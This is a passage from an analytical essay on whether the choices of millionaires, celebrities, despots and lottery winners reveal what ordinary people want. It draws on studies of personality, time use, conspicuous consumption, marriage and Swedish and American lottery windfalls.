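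The German data fit this pattern. Among the self-made millionaires, the richer ones had personalities closer to the typical millionaire's, but mainly because they were more tolerant of risk. Risk tolerance had shown the largest gap to begin with, so that gap was the most likely to remain visible in such a select group.

Comparisons among billionaires could be just as misleading about wants. Love of luxury could have driven many of them to work hard in their twenties and still be unrelated to whether they now own $2 billion or $20 billion. So even if frugal billionaires turned out to be just as rich as extravagant ones, that wouldn't show that love of luxury had no part in making anyone a billionaire. Testing that would require comparing billionaires with people who are not billionaires, preferably including some who tried to get rich and failed.

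### Celebrities

In the best-known study of famous people, Mark Young and Drew Pinsky (2006), both of the University of Southern California, gave the Narcissistic Personality Inventory to 200 actors, musicians, comedians and reality television stars. All were guests on *Loveline*, a radio call-in show that Pinsky hosted, and they took the test in the studio during breaks. For each of its 40 items, they chose between two statements, such as "I am much like everybody else" and "I am an extraordinary person".

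The celebrities averaged 17.8 out of 40 on the narcissism test, compared with 15.3 for Americans in an earlier study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Celeb note to self*. The standard deviation on this test is usually about 7, so the gap is roughly a third of a standard deviation, about half the size of the German millionaires' gap in risk tolerance. Famous women scored higher than famous men (19.26 against 17.27), although men usually score higher than women. The Last Psychiatrist's *Celebrities and Narcissism* (2008) notes that men did score higher among the 200 business students Young and Pinsky used for comparison.

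The celebrities' narcissism scores did not depend on how long they had been famous. Young concluded that narcissistic people seek out the entertainment industry, rather than becoming narcissistic once they are in it. USC went further in a press release, saying that many celebrities show narcissistic behaviour before they become famous. But Young and Pinsky tested nobody before they became famous. Their result would look the same if fame made people more narcissistic in the first few months and had no further effect. It could also hide a slow rise in narcissism, if the most narcissistic celebrities tended to lose their careers early.

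The differences between kinds of celebrity are more helpful. Reality stars scored highest for narcissism, followed by comedians, actors and musicians, and Scientific American's *TV, TV on the Wall* reports that musicians scored only a little higher than people who are not famous. If fame made people narcissistic, it should have affected musicians about as much as anyone. A musician usually needs years of practice to become famous, whereas a reality contestant mainly needs to be entertaining and want to be on television. Gidi Rubinstein (2016) tested people who had applied to appear on reality television and found that they were already more narcissistic than people who had not applied.

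Most professional actors never become rich or famous, so they too can show what performers are like without fame. Nettle (2005) compared 191 of them with samples of the general population and found that the actors were more extraverted, more open to experience, more agreeable and better at empathising. So performers are unusual even when few people have heard of them, though not in the way the narcissism scores might suggest. A film star's crowded social life may therefore reflect the tastes of actors rather than what everyone would enjoy.

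### How common are very large wants?

Personality tests give only indirect evidence about what people want. The survey that asked people in 33 countries about their "absolutely ideal" life is more direct, because it shows how many people want enormous wealth and what sort of people they are. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to choose among hypothetical lotteries. The eight lotteries had prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion (Reynolds, 2022, *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*). Using lotteries meant that nobody had to think about the work or risk that a fortune normally requires.

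Many people chose a prize between $1 million and $10 million, and in 86% of the countries most people wanted $10 million or less. Few chose $1 billion, but choices peaked again at $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia, and was 32% in the United States. Many people apparently want either a moderate sum or as much as they can get.

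Bain and Bongiorno found that people with unlimited wants tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. One might expect those values in people who set out to make a fortune. Suppose that a quarter of people have unlimited wants, and that they are five times as likely as others to become very rich. They would then make up over 60% of the very rich. An observer who assumed that the very rich were typical would wrongly conclude that most people have unlimited wants.

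The factor of five is invented, but there is reason to expect an effect of this kind. A woman who wants $5 million and builds a company worth $10 million can sell it and stop. Her competitor, who wants as much as possible, keeps going. Twenty years later, only the competitor is a billionaire and appears in articles about what rich people do with their lives, even if the two were equally talented.

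The objection that these people had never been rich and were only guessing is a good reason not to take their exact figures seriously. It is a weaker reason to trust the rich instead, because people who don't know what they would want if they were rich wouldn't necessarily want what the rich want. Most of the people who chose $100 billion had never been rich either, so inexperience can't easily explain why they differed from everyone else. Lottery winners are a better test of the objection because they became rich by chance.

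Surveys of people with different incomes provide a partial test. The economist Richard Easterlin used American data from 1975 to 1991 in which people said which of ten goods, such as a holiday home or a second car, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that wants grow as fast as incomes, so people remain about two goods short however much they earn. Easterlin had used selected parts of the dataset. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed all of it, covering 11,865 people. According to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and a substantial share had none. Only about half of respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average.

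This weakens the claim that everyone wants more as soon as they have more. It doesn't show whether the very rich keep wanting more, because a list of ten goods that includes a second car wouldn't include a yacht they might want. The surveys also compared people at different incomes rather than following the same people as they grew richer.

Money is mostly a means to other things. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked people how much they value those other things. Their 3,358 American respondents rated how much they currently had of various aspects of well-being, from 0 to 100, and then chose between small improvements, such as four more points of one aspect or five of another. The main estimates come from the 896 people who did this for all 126 aspects. Parents valued one more point of "your children's health" as much as 67 points of an average aspect. Family,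 financial security and health ranked at the top, and status ranked at the bottom.

People may be reluctant to admit that they care about status. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues had respondents rate which wants someone might play down to avoid looking bad. Adjusting for these ratings moved relative income up in the ranking and a partner's health down, but the overall order barely changed. Respondents could also have been hiding their love of status from themselves, which no such adjustment would catch.

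Americans seem to think that other people care about status more than they do themselves. In the *Success Index* (2019), a survey of more than 5,000 Americans by the think tank Populace, 97% said that people are successful if they have followed their own interests and talents to become the best they can be at what they care about most. But 92% thought that most other people would call someone successful for being rich, having a high-profile career or being well known. Almost anyone would agree with the first definition, and the 97% may include many people who would love to be famous. Still, if most people are wrong about what others want, they may find the argument from the rich more convincing than they should.

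One result from Benjamin and colleagues counts against explaining everything by selection. For most of the core aspects they studied, people who had less of an aspect valued improving it more. A billionaire whose family is already healthy and secure might therefore care a good deal about prestige even if her underlying tastes are ordinary, because prestige is one of the few things she could still use more of.

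The researchers suggest a way to tell whether people have different amounts of something because of their circumstances or because of their tastes. If circumstances explain the difference, the people with the least should be the keenest to get more, but if tastes explain it, the people with the most should be, since they went to the most trouble to get it. By this test, a billionaire with ordinary tastes should care less about another million than a teacher does, and a billionaire who cares more was probably never typical.

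### Political views

The political opinions of the wealthy raise the same question. For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 rich people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Only 35% of them agreed that the federal government should spend whatever is necessary to ensure that all children have really good public schools, compared with 87% of the general public. A minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty had the support of 40% of the wealthy and 78% of the public. The sample was small and came from one city, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

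The opinions of the rich don't have to reflect unusual tastes, however. A rich man pays more than most people towards public schools and can send his own children to private ones. He may want what everyone else wants, good schooling for his children and a low tax bill, but benefit less from public spending. A nurse who came into $7.5 million might soon agree with him. In that case his opinions would be fair evidence of what people would support if they were rich, but very poor evidence of what they support now.

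Rich people in different industries disagree about politics, so self-interest can't explain all of their political views. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs. Most supported redistribution, including higher taxes on people like themselves, but opposed much government regulation of business. Few other wealthy Americans hold both views. The researchers also compared computer science students with biology students and found signs of the same outlook in the computer science students, who had not yet made any money.

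The founders of technology companies probably held some of their political views before they became rich. Someone who wanted to know how people vote once they can afford anything would get nearly opposite answers on taxes from these founders and from rich Chicagoans.

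## Do wealth and fame remove limits on choice or replace them?

Wealth may remove some limits on choice and impose others. If so, the lives of rich people are a poor guide to what people want, even if their tastes were ordinary before they made their money. A lottery winner who builds a high wall round her garden may dislike walls as much as her old neighbours do, but feel she needs one for security now that she is rich.

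### What money lifts, leaves and adds

The most obvious limit that money removes is price. Money also spares rich people much drudgery, since they can pay others to clean, drive and stand in queues. This seems worth paying for. *Buying time promotes happiness* (2017) reports that people who buy time-saving services are more satisfied with their lives, and that working adults in a field experiment were happier after spending money to save time than after spending it on a material purchase. The hours people now spend cleaning may therefore show very little about how they would like to spend a Saturday.

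Even the wealthy cannot buy a longer day. The economist Daniel Hamermesh, whose work econlife (2019) summarises, counts about 42 million minutes in a typical life of 79 years. High earners can afford to do more things in that time but often have less of it free. American doctors work ten hours a week more than the average, and professors work six hours more. A surgeon who never takes up sailing may want to sail as much as anyone else but have less time for it.

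Money also largely can't control ageing or other people's affection. A rich man can pay for good doctors and company, but he can't buy youth or love. Money may even make affection harder to recognise, because he can't easily tell which friends would stay in touch if he lost it. *Wealthy?*, a survey by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, found that millionaires had an average of 537 people in their business networks, while 38% of wealthy respondents had a small number of really good friends. Many people who aren't rich would also say they have only a few really good friends, so the survey doesn't show that money was the cause.

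Wealth and fame also bring limits of their own. Rich people have to think about burglars and kidnappers, and strangers take pictures of famous people on ordinary errands. Relatives and employees come to depend on them, so a founder who would like to retire may feel that she can't. Assets take work to insure and repair, and anyone who hires a manager to do it has to supervise the manager. Good figures on these burdens are scarce. In ABN AMRO MeesPierson's *de Vermogensmonitor 2017* (2017), 78.2% of wealthy Dutch respondents felt safe at home, but without a figure for everyone else it is hard to know whether that is low.

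Some of these limits are easier to escape than others. A man who complains about running five houses can sell four of them. If he keeps them, he presumably thinks they are worth the trouble, so they are still fair evidence of what he wants. But a film star can't get rid of her fame, so if she buys a private island, she may only want the privacy that a bus driver already has on any beach.

### How millionaires spend their days

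If money lifted the main limits on how people live, millionaires should spend their days very differently from everyone else. *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (Smeets, Whillans and colleagues, 2019) tested this in the Netherlands. In the first study, 863 millionaires and 1,232 people from the general population reported what they had done the day before. Affluent Savvy's *Do millionaires have free time?* puts average wealth at about €2.4 million for the millionaires and €32,000 for the general population group.

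Millionaires and other people spent their days in surprisingly similar ways. Both groups worked for the same amount of time and spent around 46% of their time on leisure, according to Pulse Kenya's *Millionaires are happier than the average person*. In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (2018), millionaires spent as long as other people on cooking, shopping and eating, and longer on household chores.

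Millionaires and the general population differed mainly in their kind of leisure. Millionaires gave 22% of their time to active leisure, such as exercise, hobbies, volunteering and socialising, and 24.3% to passive leisure, such as television and naps. The general population gave 15.7% and 30.2%. Each gap, about six percentage points, would be about an hour in a sixteen-hour waking day. The second study, of 690 affluent people and 306 others, found that the affluent had more control over what they did at work.

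The writer Dawn Teh, quoted by Pulse Kenya, concluded that people gravitate towards active leisure and autonomy at work once financial constraints are gone. This infers what people in general want from what the rich do, and selection could undermine it. Wealthy Germans were more extraverted and open to experience than other people, and if the Dutch millionaires were too, they might have joined tennis clubs on any income. But Smeets and colleagues suggest that people with more control over their work may come home less tired (Skelin, 2020, *Millionaires are happier in part*), which would support Teh's conclusion. If so, a warehouse worker who spends his evenings watching television does so because he is tired, and he might well play tennis if he had the energy.

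The similarities are harder to fit into the argument. Perhaps ordinary people already spend their time much as they would like, or perhaps work, meals and children take up so much of anybody's day that money can change little of it. On either view, we can learn little about human wants from the millionaires' timetables that we couldn't learn from other people's. Time spent on chores is the most puzzling similarity, since someone with €2.4 million can afford a cleaner. The millionaires may not have minded housework, or their larger houses may have created more of it.

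Similar averages can hide differences in how people live, though. In another survey by ABN AMRO, 60% of wealthy Dutch people did paid work, against 68% of others, but those who worked averaged 37 hours a week, against 33 for other workers. Counting those who didn't work, both groups averaged about 22 hours a week (0.60 × 37 ≈ 22.2 and 0.68 × 33 ≈ 22.4). Some of the rich had apparently used their money to stop working, or were old enough to have retired, while others worked longer than most people do.

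Money may also change daily life unusually little in the Netherlands. Skelin reports the researchers' warning that the gap between rich and poor is smaller there than in some countries, and that the Dutch government encourages everyone to play sport. Both Dutch groups spent 12% of their time on phones and computers. In the United States, by contrast, Sarah Stanley Fallaw surveyed more than 600 millionaires and found that they spent about 2.5 hours a week on social media, compared with 14 for the average American. Dutch millionaires who cook dinner also live very differently from billionaires who employ chefs.

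### Yachts and other positional goods

Billionaires can buy bigger yachts, but they still have only 24 hours in a day. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that the rich advertise their wealth by conspicuously consuming more than others. If he was right, much of what they buy consists of positional goods, which are valued for how they compare with what others have.

Suppose three people own yachts of 40, 50 and 60 metres, and each cares only about having a longer yacht than the others. Each then orders a new one twice as long. The new yachts measure 80, 100 and 120 metres, so nobody's rank has changed, though all three owners have paid a great deal. But if the owner of the 60-metre yacht had kept it while the others bought new ones, it would have gone from the longest to the shortest. An observer who saw all three reject shorter, cheaper yachts would naturally infer that they wanted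 length for its own sake, when they only wanted to outrank each other.

One way to find out whether yacht owners want size or rank would be to offer them a deal in which everyone's yacht shrinks by half and everyone gets a refund. Owners who care only about rank would accept at once, while those who like long decks would hesitate, even though their rank wouldn't change. Ordinary purchases don't provide this test, because no buyer can choose the size of everyone else's yacht.

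Yacht owners' spending is still evidence that they want to outrank other people, and many people who will never own a yacht may share that desire. In 1985 the economist Robert Frank explained that when people compete for rank through goods others can see, each household has a reason to spend more on those goods and less on things nobody sees, such as insurance. If every household does this, they all end up with less insurance than they would like and the same rank as before. Rich people limit one another's choices in this way, and having more money doesn't help because their rivals have more too.

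The economist Ori Heffetz tested whether visible goods take a growing share of spending as people get richer. In a telephone survey that began in 2004, he asked 480 American adults how quickly they would notice that someone they had just met spent more than average on each of 31 kinds of goods and services. He then compared the answers with each category's elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on the category rises when a household's total spending rises by 1%. A category with an elasticity above 1 takes a growing share of the budget as total spending rises.

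Heffetz first reported in *A test of conspicuous consumption* that the more noticeable categories tended to have higher elasticities, and he got nearly the same result with newer data in *Expenditure Visibility and Consumer Behavior* (2018). He estimated that a category as noticeable as cars would have an elasticity about 0.8 higher than one as noticeable as car insurance. But noticeability explained only 17% of the variation between categories. In the original data, it explained 19% to 32% among the richest three-fifths of households and at most 8% among the rest, so noticeability seems to matter more to spending as people grow richer.

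Heffetz could explain far more of the variation (59%) by also asking how quickly people would notice someone spending *less* than average. People were about as likely to notice low spending on jewellery as on groceries, but much more likely to notice high spending on jewellery. He suggests this is because big spenders on some goods draw attention to them, for example by mentioning a designer or sharing photographs of a trip. Jewellery, air travel and hotels stood out most in this way, and they were among the five categories with the highest elasticities, along with cars and education.

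This doesn't prove that people buy these things in order to be seen. Heffetz shows that people could instead be paying attention to jewellery because it is mostly the rich who buy a lot of it. *Status and the Demand for Visible Goods* (Clingingsmith and Sheremeta, 2017) avoids this problem with an experiment that varied whether purchases were public or private, and whether participants' spending money was linked to status or assigned at random. When the money was linked to status, making purchases public greatly increased demand for the product. The product was the same either way, so the extra demand came from being seen. The very rich usually buy under similar conditions, since other people can see their houses and treat their wealth as a mark of status.

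### Do the rich want what salesmen want them to want?

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb thinks the rich are unreliable guides to human desires for a different reason, because their preferences are not their own. He says people who get rich lose control of their preferences and take on new ones that suit whoever is selling to them, complicating their lives and making themselves miserable. He tells of a dinner companion who insisted on a stuffy Michelin-starred restaurant when they could have gone to a casual Greek taverna. By contrast, *Skin in the Game* (Taleb, 2015) describes monks who lived by begging and were completely free because they wanted so little.

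The claim rests on a plausible mechanism. Rich people lose little by choosing carelessly, so they have less reason to learn from their mistakes, and a seller can make more by persuading one of them than by persuading a hundred clerks. They are also likely to depend on advice when they buy a yacht or a painting, and the people who know most about yachts often sell them for a living.

The evidence on misery goes against Taleb, with no sign that wealth makes most people miserable. Matthew Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two groups of wealthy people, numbering 49 and 2,129, and found that the wealthy were substantially happier. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), studied more than 4,000 millionaires and found that the richer ones were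 moderately happier, as were those who had earned their money rather than inherited it. Happier people may be better at getting rich, though, and the wealthy might be happier still if they stopped listening to salesmen.

Taleb could drop the claim that the rich are miserable and still argue that salespeople shape their choices, since a happy man may have let a salesman choose his watch. The Dutch time diaries count against a strong version of that argument, because the millionaires' extra active leisure included exercise and volunteering, and sellers earn little from volunteering. Taleb's dinner companion may have actually liked the food, and it is unclear that the rich are more suggestible than anyone else, since advertisers work hard on ordinary people too.

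A better test would compare rich people whose advisers earn a commission with similar people whose advisers charge a flat fee. If the first group bought far more yachts, sellers would probably be shaping what they want. For now, Taleb's claim is a good reason to be suspicious of large, rare purchases that buyers don't understand well, but a much weaker reason to ignore rich people's everyday choices, such as what they eat for breakfast.

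### Harems and marriages

Sex and family life are a harder case because they involve other people, who have wants of their own. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction*, Betzig (1986) drew on accounts of how more than a hundred societies settled conflicts, and read the harems of despots as evidence of what men want once they are free to act. The anthropologist Donald Symons had made a similar argument in 1979, using the lives of gay men as evidence. He thought heterosexual men have to compromise with women, who are on average less interested in casual sex. Gay men don't, so in his view their larger numbers of partners show what most men would do without that compromise.

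The historical pattern behind Betzig's argument is broad. *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, 2012) reports that about 85% of the societies anthropologists have recorded let men marry more than one wife. Men with more status or wealth took more wives, even among highly egalitarian foragers, and autocrats from Tonga to China kept harems of a hundred or more women and girls. This is fairly good evidence that many men want more than one partner and will act on this if they can, because such a consistent pattern is hard to explain by the personalities of a few tyrants or the fashions of one court.

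It is much weaker evidence that they want a hundred. A ruler who spent every evening with a different member of a harem that size would see each of them three or four times a year. He may have collected wives partly to outdo other rulers, as the yacht owners did with longer yachts, or to form alliances with the wives' families. Another explanation is evolutionary, since a man with many mates can have far more children than a woman with many mates can. *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography* argues that evidence from animals and humans supports this general idea, although critics have refined it. But the life that would give a man the most children may not be the one he would choose after careful reflection.

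The marriages of today's rich seem to suggest the opposite. Wealth gaps are larger than ever, yet a billionaire in most rich countries can have only one wife at a time. Henrich and colleagues point out that this is historically unusual and that many bans on polygyny are recent. Japan introduced one in 1880, China in 1953 and India in 1955. Money therefore doesn't remove this legal limit, at least for a man who wants to stay in his country. He can still have affairs or divorce and remarry, and Henrich and colleagues stress that a society's marriage rules never fully determine what people do.

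The history of Mormon marriage shows how much behaviour can change when the rules do. American authorities gradually suppressed Mormon plural marriage between the 1840s and 1890. In 1830 the scope for sexual selection, which depends on how unevenly people have children, was 2.4 times as great among Mormon men as among Mormon women. By the late nineteenth century the ratio had fallen to 1.17. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that other things changed over the same period, but men's desires seem unlikely to have changed as much as their families did. Someone who inferred those desires from marriage records would have reached different conclusions in different decades.

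Henrich and colleagues say that people also partly internalise norms, so that following them becomes rewarding in itself, apart from any fear of punishment. A rich man who stays faithful because he fears the newspapers is constrained, but one who would be ashamed to cheat on his wife has come to want what the norm requires, and it would be strange to say that his real desire is for a harem. The despot, who grew up in a court where great men had many wives, has likewise come to want what the norms around him required.

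Henrich and colleagues are also puzzled that monogamy spread, since the wealthy aristocrats who stood to lose most from it often had the most influence over the law. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, they argue that monogamous societies outcompeted others, partly because they had fewer unmarried men and so less crime. If they are right, monogamy could have spread whatever the aristocrats wanted, so its success is little evidence that these men didn't much want extra wives.

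Neither the harem nor the modern marriage shows desire without limits. Laws and norms limit modern husbands, while despots escaped many of their own limits by imposing worse ones on women. Symons's example is better in one respect, because both partners were free to refuse. But while the circumstances of gay men in the 1970s removed one limit on men, they added several others. Gay men could not marry each other, and couples who lived together openly risked their jobs and families, so short and secret relationships were often safer.

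All these arguments are mainly about men, and the harem also leaves out most men's wishes. Henrich and colleagues imagine a society of twenty men and twenty women in which the twelve men of highest status marry. The top five of them take a second wife, the top two a third and the top man a fourth. All twenty women are then married (12 + 5 + 2 + 1), and eight men have no wife, although no man has more than four. So even if every man wanted several wives, a ruler's household could not show how men in general would live if all were as free as he was.

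Some of the women might have agreed to this arrangement. Henrich and colleagues argue that when men differ greatly in status, a woman may prefer sharing a rich husband to having a poor one to herself. Her choice would show only that she preferred sharing to the alternative, not that she liked it. Many women had less choice than that. In 28 countries where polygyny was common, women first married at an average age of 19.9, to men 6.4 years older. In 58 comparable monogamous countries, they first married at an average age of 25.0, to men 2.8 years older. The polygynous countries were also much poorer, which may explain part of the difference, but Henrich and colleagues think that competition for wives also leads men to tighten their control over daughters and sisters. We can't tell what the women in a despot's harem wanted without knowing how many would have left if the guards had let them.

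## What happens to ordinary people's wants when they become rich or powerful?

To learn what people do when money limits them less, economists can study *windfalls*, which people receive by chance rather than because of their own traits. A billionaire's character may have helped make her rich, but a lottery draw doesn't depend on what the players want. If winners then live differently from losers who had the same chance of winning, the money is very probably the reason. Experimenters have also given people money, in one case $10,000 each, but only lotteries regularly hand out hundreds of thousands of dollars at random.

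### How the Swedish lottery studies work

People who buy more lottery tickets win more often, and keen gamblers may want different things from everyone else. Comparing winners with the general population would therefore bring back a selection effect. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by comparing Swedish players only with others who had the same chance of winning any given sum.

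The researchers used three lotteries. Kombi is a monthly subscription lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party. The researchers matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month and did not win. Triss is a scratch card. Some winners go on a morning television show and draw a second ticket, worth either $7,000 to $700,000 or a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. Everyone on the show has already won something, so the researchers compared people who drew large prizes with people who drew small ones under the same rules in the same year. The third lottery came with a savings account that offered a monthly prize draw in place of some of the interest. One group consists of the 1,509 savers who each won exactly one fixed prize in December 1990.

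The researchers used government registers to follow about 200,000 people of working age. As a check, they tested whether age, sex, education or earlier earnings predicted who within a group won more, and found no sign that they did. Most prizes were tiny, but more than 5,500 exceeded $14,000, and almost 1,500 exceeded $140,000 (a million Swedish kronor). Most of the information comes from the large prizes, because comparing someone who won $200 with someone who won $300 reveals little.

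### Do winners stop working?

A Swedish lottery prize of $140,000 lowered a winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5% of the sample average, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Winners worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and the share with a job fell by two percentage points. The prize was worth about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, so few winners could have retired on it, and the fact that they kept working doesn't show that they loved their jobs.

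The winners were no more likely than others to change employer, occupation or industry. They also earned less from self-employment, as did American winners. Swedish winners tended to put their savings into safe bonds rather than shares. This fits the German finding that self-made millionaires tolerate risk unusually well, since people who became richer by chance didn't start to behave like founders.

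American lottery winners cut back on work more than Swedish ones. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to compare 90,731 people who had won at least $30,000 with people who won in later years. For every extra $100 of wealth, winners earned about $2.30 less a year, roughly twice the Swedish figure. The researchers also spread the winnings over people's remaining lives to estimate how households used the money each year. For each extra dollar in a given year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less in tax as a result, and spent 60 cents more.

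This is good evidence for part of Keynes's forecast. A prize, like the unearned income of his English gentlemen, produces only the income effect, and in the United States that effect is large enough to suggest that many people would like more leisure.

But the gap between the two countries makes it hard to infer a single human preference from the winners' behavior. Swedes may value leisure less, or they may already have had as much as they wanted. Taxes and pensions also differ. Golosov and colleagues warn economists against using one country's estimates in models of another. Responses varied within the United States too. Households in the top quarter of incomes gave up $3.10 of earnings for each $100 won, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter, but poorer winners were more than twice as likely to stop working altogether.

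These prizes would not have made the typical winner rich. The median American win was $68,000 before tax. Winners of more than $1 million reduced their yearly earnings by less than $1 for every $100 they won, compared with more than $5.50 among those who won under $300,000. Earnings can't fall below zero, so a person who has already quit can't reduce them further in response to a larger prize. The smaller reduction per $100 therefore doesn't mean that the big winners liked work more.

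Researchers have mostly had to rely on surveys to learn who keeps working after a very large win. In a 2013 Gallup poll, two-thirds of American workers said they would keep working if they won $10 million. For *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed lottery winners in Ohio and Iowa. The 117 people in their final sample had won $3.63 million on average, with prizes from $23,000 to $31.8 million. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*, 63% of those who replied had stayed full time with the same employer.

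Stated and revealed preferences seem to agree here, but only 16% of the winners who received the survey returned it. People who had quit and moved away may have been less likely to answer. In one earlier survey by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan, nearly 80% of people who had won $1 million left their jobs, but in another only about a quarter did.

The differences Arvey and colleagues found between winners are more useful than the average. They asked winners how important work was in their lives, and the answers predicted who kept working, especially among those with larger prizes. Someone who wins $50,000 usually has to keep working whether she likes her job or hates it, but with $5 million she stays only if she likes it. In that case, a large windfall does show what people want, but they want different things. However, the researchers could only ask after the win, and people who had stayed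 at work may have called it important because they were still doing it.

Company founders often keep working long after they could afford to stop, but this doesn't show that people in general want to work when they don't need the money, because stopping costs a founder much more income than it costs a lottery winner. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) found that the profits of private American firms fell by about three-quarters after an owner retired or died early. A founder who retires may therefore give up most of a very large income, whereas the average winner in the American tax data had been earning about $35,000 a year. Founders have also already shown that they will put up with long hours. A fairer comparison would look at founders who have sold their companies, since stopping would cost them no more than it costs a lottery winner.

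### Marriage, divorce and children

Lottery prizes can show whether some married people would leave if they could afford to. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) followed the families of Swedish lottery winners for up to ten years. A $140,000 prize nearly doubled a married woman's chance of divorcing within two years, but only among women with low incomes. After ten years there was no clear difference, so the researchers suggest that the money mostly hastened the end of marriages that were already failing. For at least some of these women, then, staying married had not revealed a preference for their husbands.

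For an unmarried man, winning $140,000 raised the chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 30%. Married men who won were, if anything, less likely to divorce. After ten years, male winners had 0.056 more children per $140,000 won, or about one extra child for every eighteen men who won that amount. An estimated 20% to 40% of this increase came from the men spending more years married. Women who won showed no clear change in marriage or number of children.

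These results give little support to the idea that ordinary men would live like Betzig's despots if they had the money. Swedish men who won became more likely to marry and to stay married. But the law allowed them only one wife, registers don't record affairs, and $140,000 is too little to support a harem for long.

In the United States, money seems to affect marriage similarly for men and women. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, studied more than 888,000 lottery winners aged 25 to 44 who had won at least $1,000. Each $100,000 raised an unmarried winner's chance of being married a year later by about 2.7 percentage points. About half of this effect remained after five years, because some couples had only married sooner than they otherwise would have and some of the new marriages failed. Winners also had children sooner, but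 not more children over the five years. If the money increased divorce among winners who were already married, it did so mainly in states where they could hope to keep more of the prize.

Money may make other people more willing to marry the winners, so the extra marriages don't necessarily show that the winners had wanted to marry all along. Bulman and colleagues found some evidence that the new spouses earned above-average wages, which suggests that winners had become more attractive partners. A windfall can therefore give a person more choices both by paying for things she couldn't afford and by changing how other people treat her, and these effects can't be separated just by making the prize random.

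### Are winners satisfied, and do they think differently?

If people quickly get used to money, lottery winners should soon feel no better off than before and start wanting more. To test this, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They published their analysis plan beforehand. They also left lotteries out of the invitation so that winners wouldn't answer with their luck in mind. 69% of those contacted took part.

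Each $100,000 increased life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a 0-to-10 scale, a small effect that showed no sign of fading. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations and seemed to account for most of the overall improvement. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were also positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

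Winners' lasting satisfaction with their finances counts against the strongest version of the claim that wants grow as fast as means. If their aspirations had risen as fast as their wealth, they would presumably no longer be pleased with their finances ten years later. Lindqvist and colleagues note that winners of large prizes in Sweden spend the money slowly, over well more than a decade, and that Kaplan found no lavish spending sprees among American winners. In a survey of Swedish winners by the sociologist Bengt Larsson, status appeared to matter little to how they spent their prizes. Either typical people care less about showing off wealth than yacht owners do, or these prizes were too small to make showing off worthwhile.

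*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) reports that winners in the same survey became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. Their views shifted by 0.044 standard deviations per $100,000 won, on an index of attitudes to these taxes. They had a financial reason to change their views, since a person who had won $100,000 could owe up to about $800 a year on it if Sweden brought back its old wealth tax.

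The researchers detected no change on most other questions. Winners supported redistribution about as much as before, and were no more willing to excuse dishonest or immoral behaviour. They also didn't come to believe that success is due to hard work, although a lottery win is unlikely to teach anyone that. The estimates leaned slightly to the political right overall, so larger prizes might have moved people further. But they suggest that the nurse who comes into $7.5 million would more readily agree with rich Chicagoans about the taxes she now has to pay than about other issues.

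### What lottery winners can't show

Only eight people in the survey had won more than $1 million. Even the best Triss ticket, which pays about $7,000 a month for fifty years, is worth roughly $2.6 million today, and a billionaire has nearly 400 times as much. We can't safely extend the Swedish results to billionaires. Someone with $2.6 million may cut her hours and pay off her house, but she has no chef, bodyguards or reporters at the gate, so she doesn't face many of the choices that billionaires do.

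People who play lotteries have also chosen to play, and they may want different things from people who don't. This is less of a problem in Sweden than elsewhere, because about half the population held prize-linked savings accounts in the late 1980s. Swedish players resembled other people of their age and sex in income and marital status, though buyers of Triss and Kombi tickets had less education. In the American tax data, winners were more often single and male than other taxpayers. These comparisons can't rule out differences in what players wanted, since a person who felt she already had enough might never have bought a ticket.

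A lottery winner's friends usually don't become rich too. If people want what their neighbours have, a winner surrounded by modest houses may be content with a new kitchen, while an equally rich founder who moves to a street where everyone has a boat may want one as well. Lottery winners' restraint could therefore come partly from their surroundings.

Winners also keep old habits. The average player in the Swedish study of work was 48 and had lived on an ordinary wage for decades. Like the wealthy husband who kept eating stale bread because he grew up in the Depression, she may be unable to want things she would have enjoyed if she had been rich at twenty. Some economists also worry that people treat lottery money as less their own than money they earned. Cesarini and colleagues think this is unlikely because married winners reduced their work more than their spouses did, which suggests that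 the winners felt entitled to the prize.

These problems make lottery winners a poor guide to how most people would live with a billion dollars. They matter less if the question is what people want now but can't quite afford. For that question, a $100,000 prize may be better evidence than a fortune, because it lets a winner buy more without changing her friends, her town or most of her habits.

### Does power reveal people or change them?

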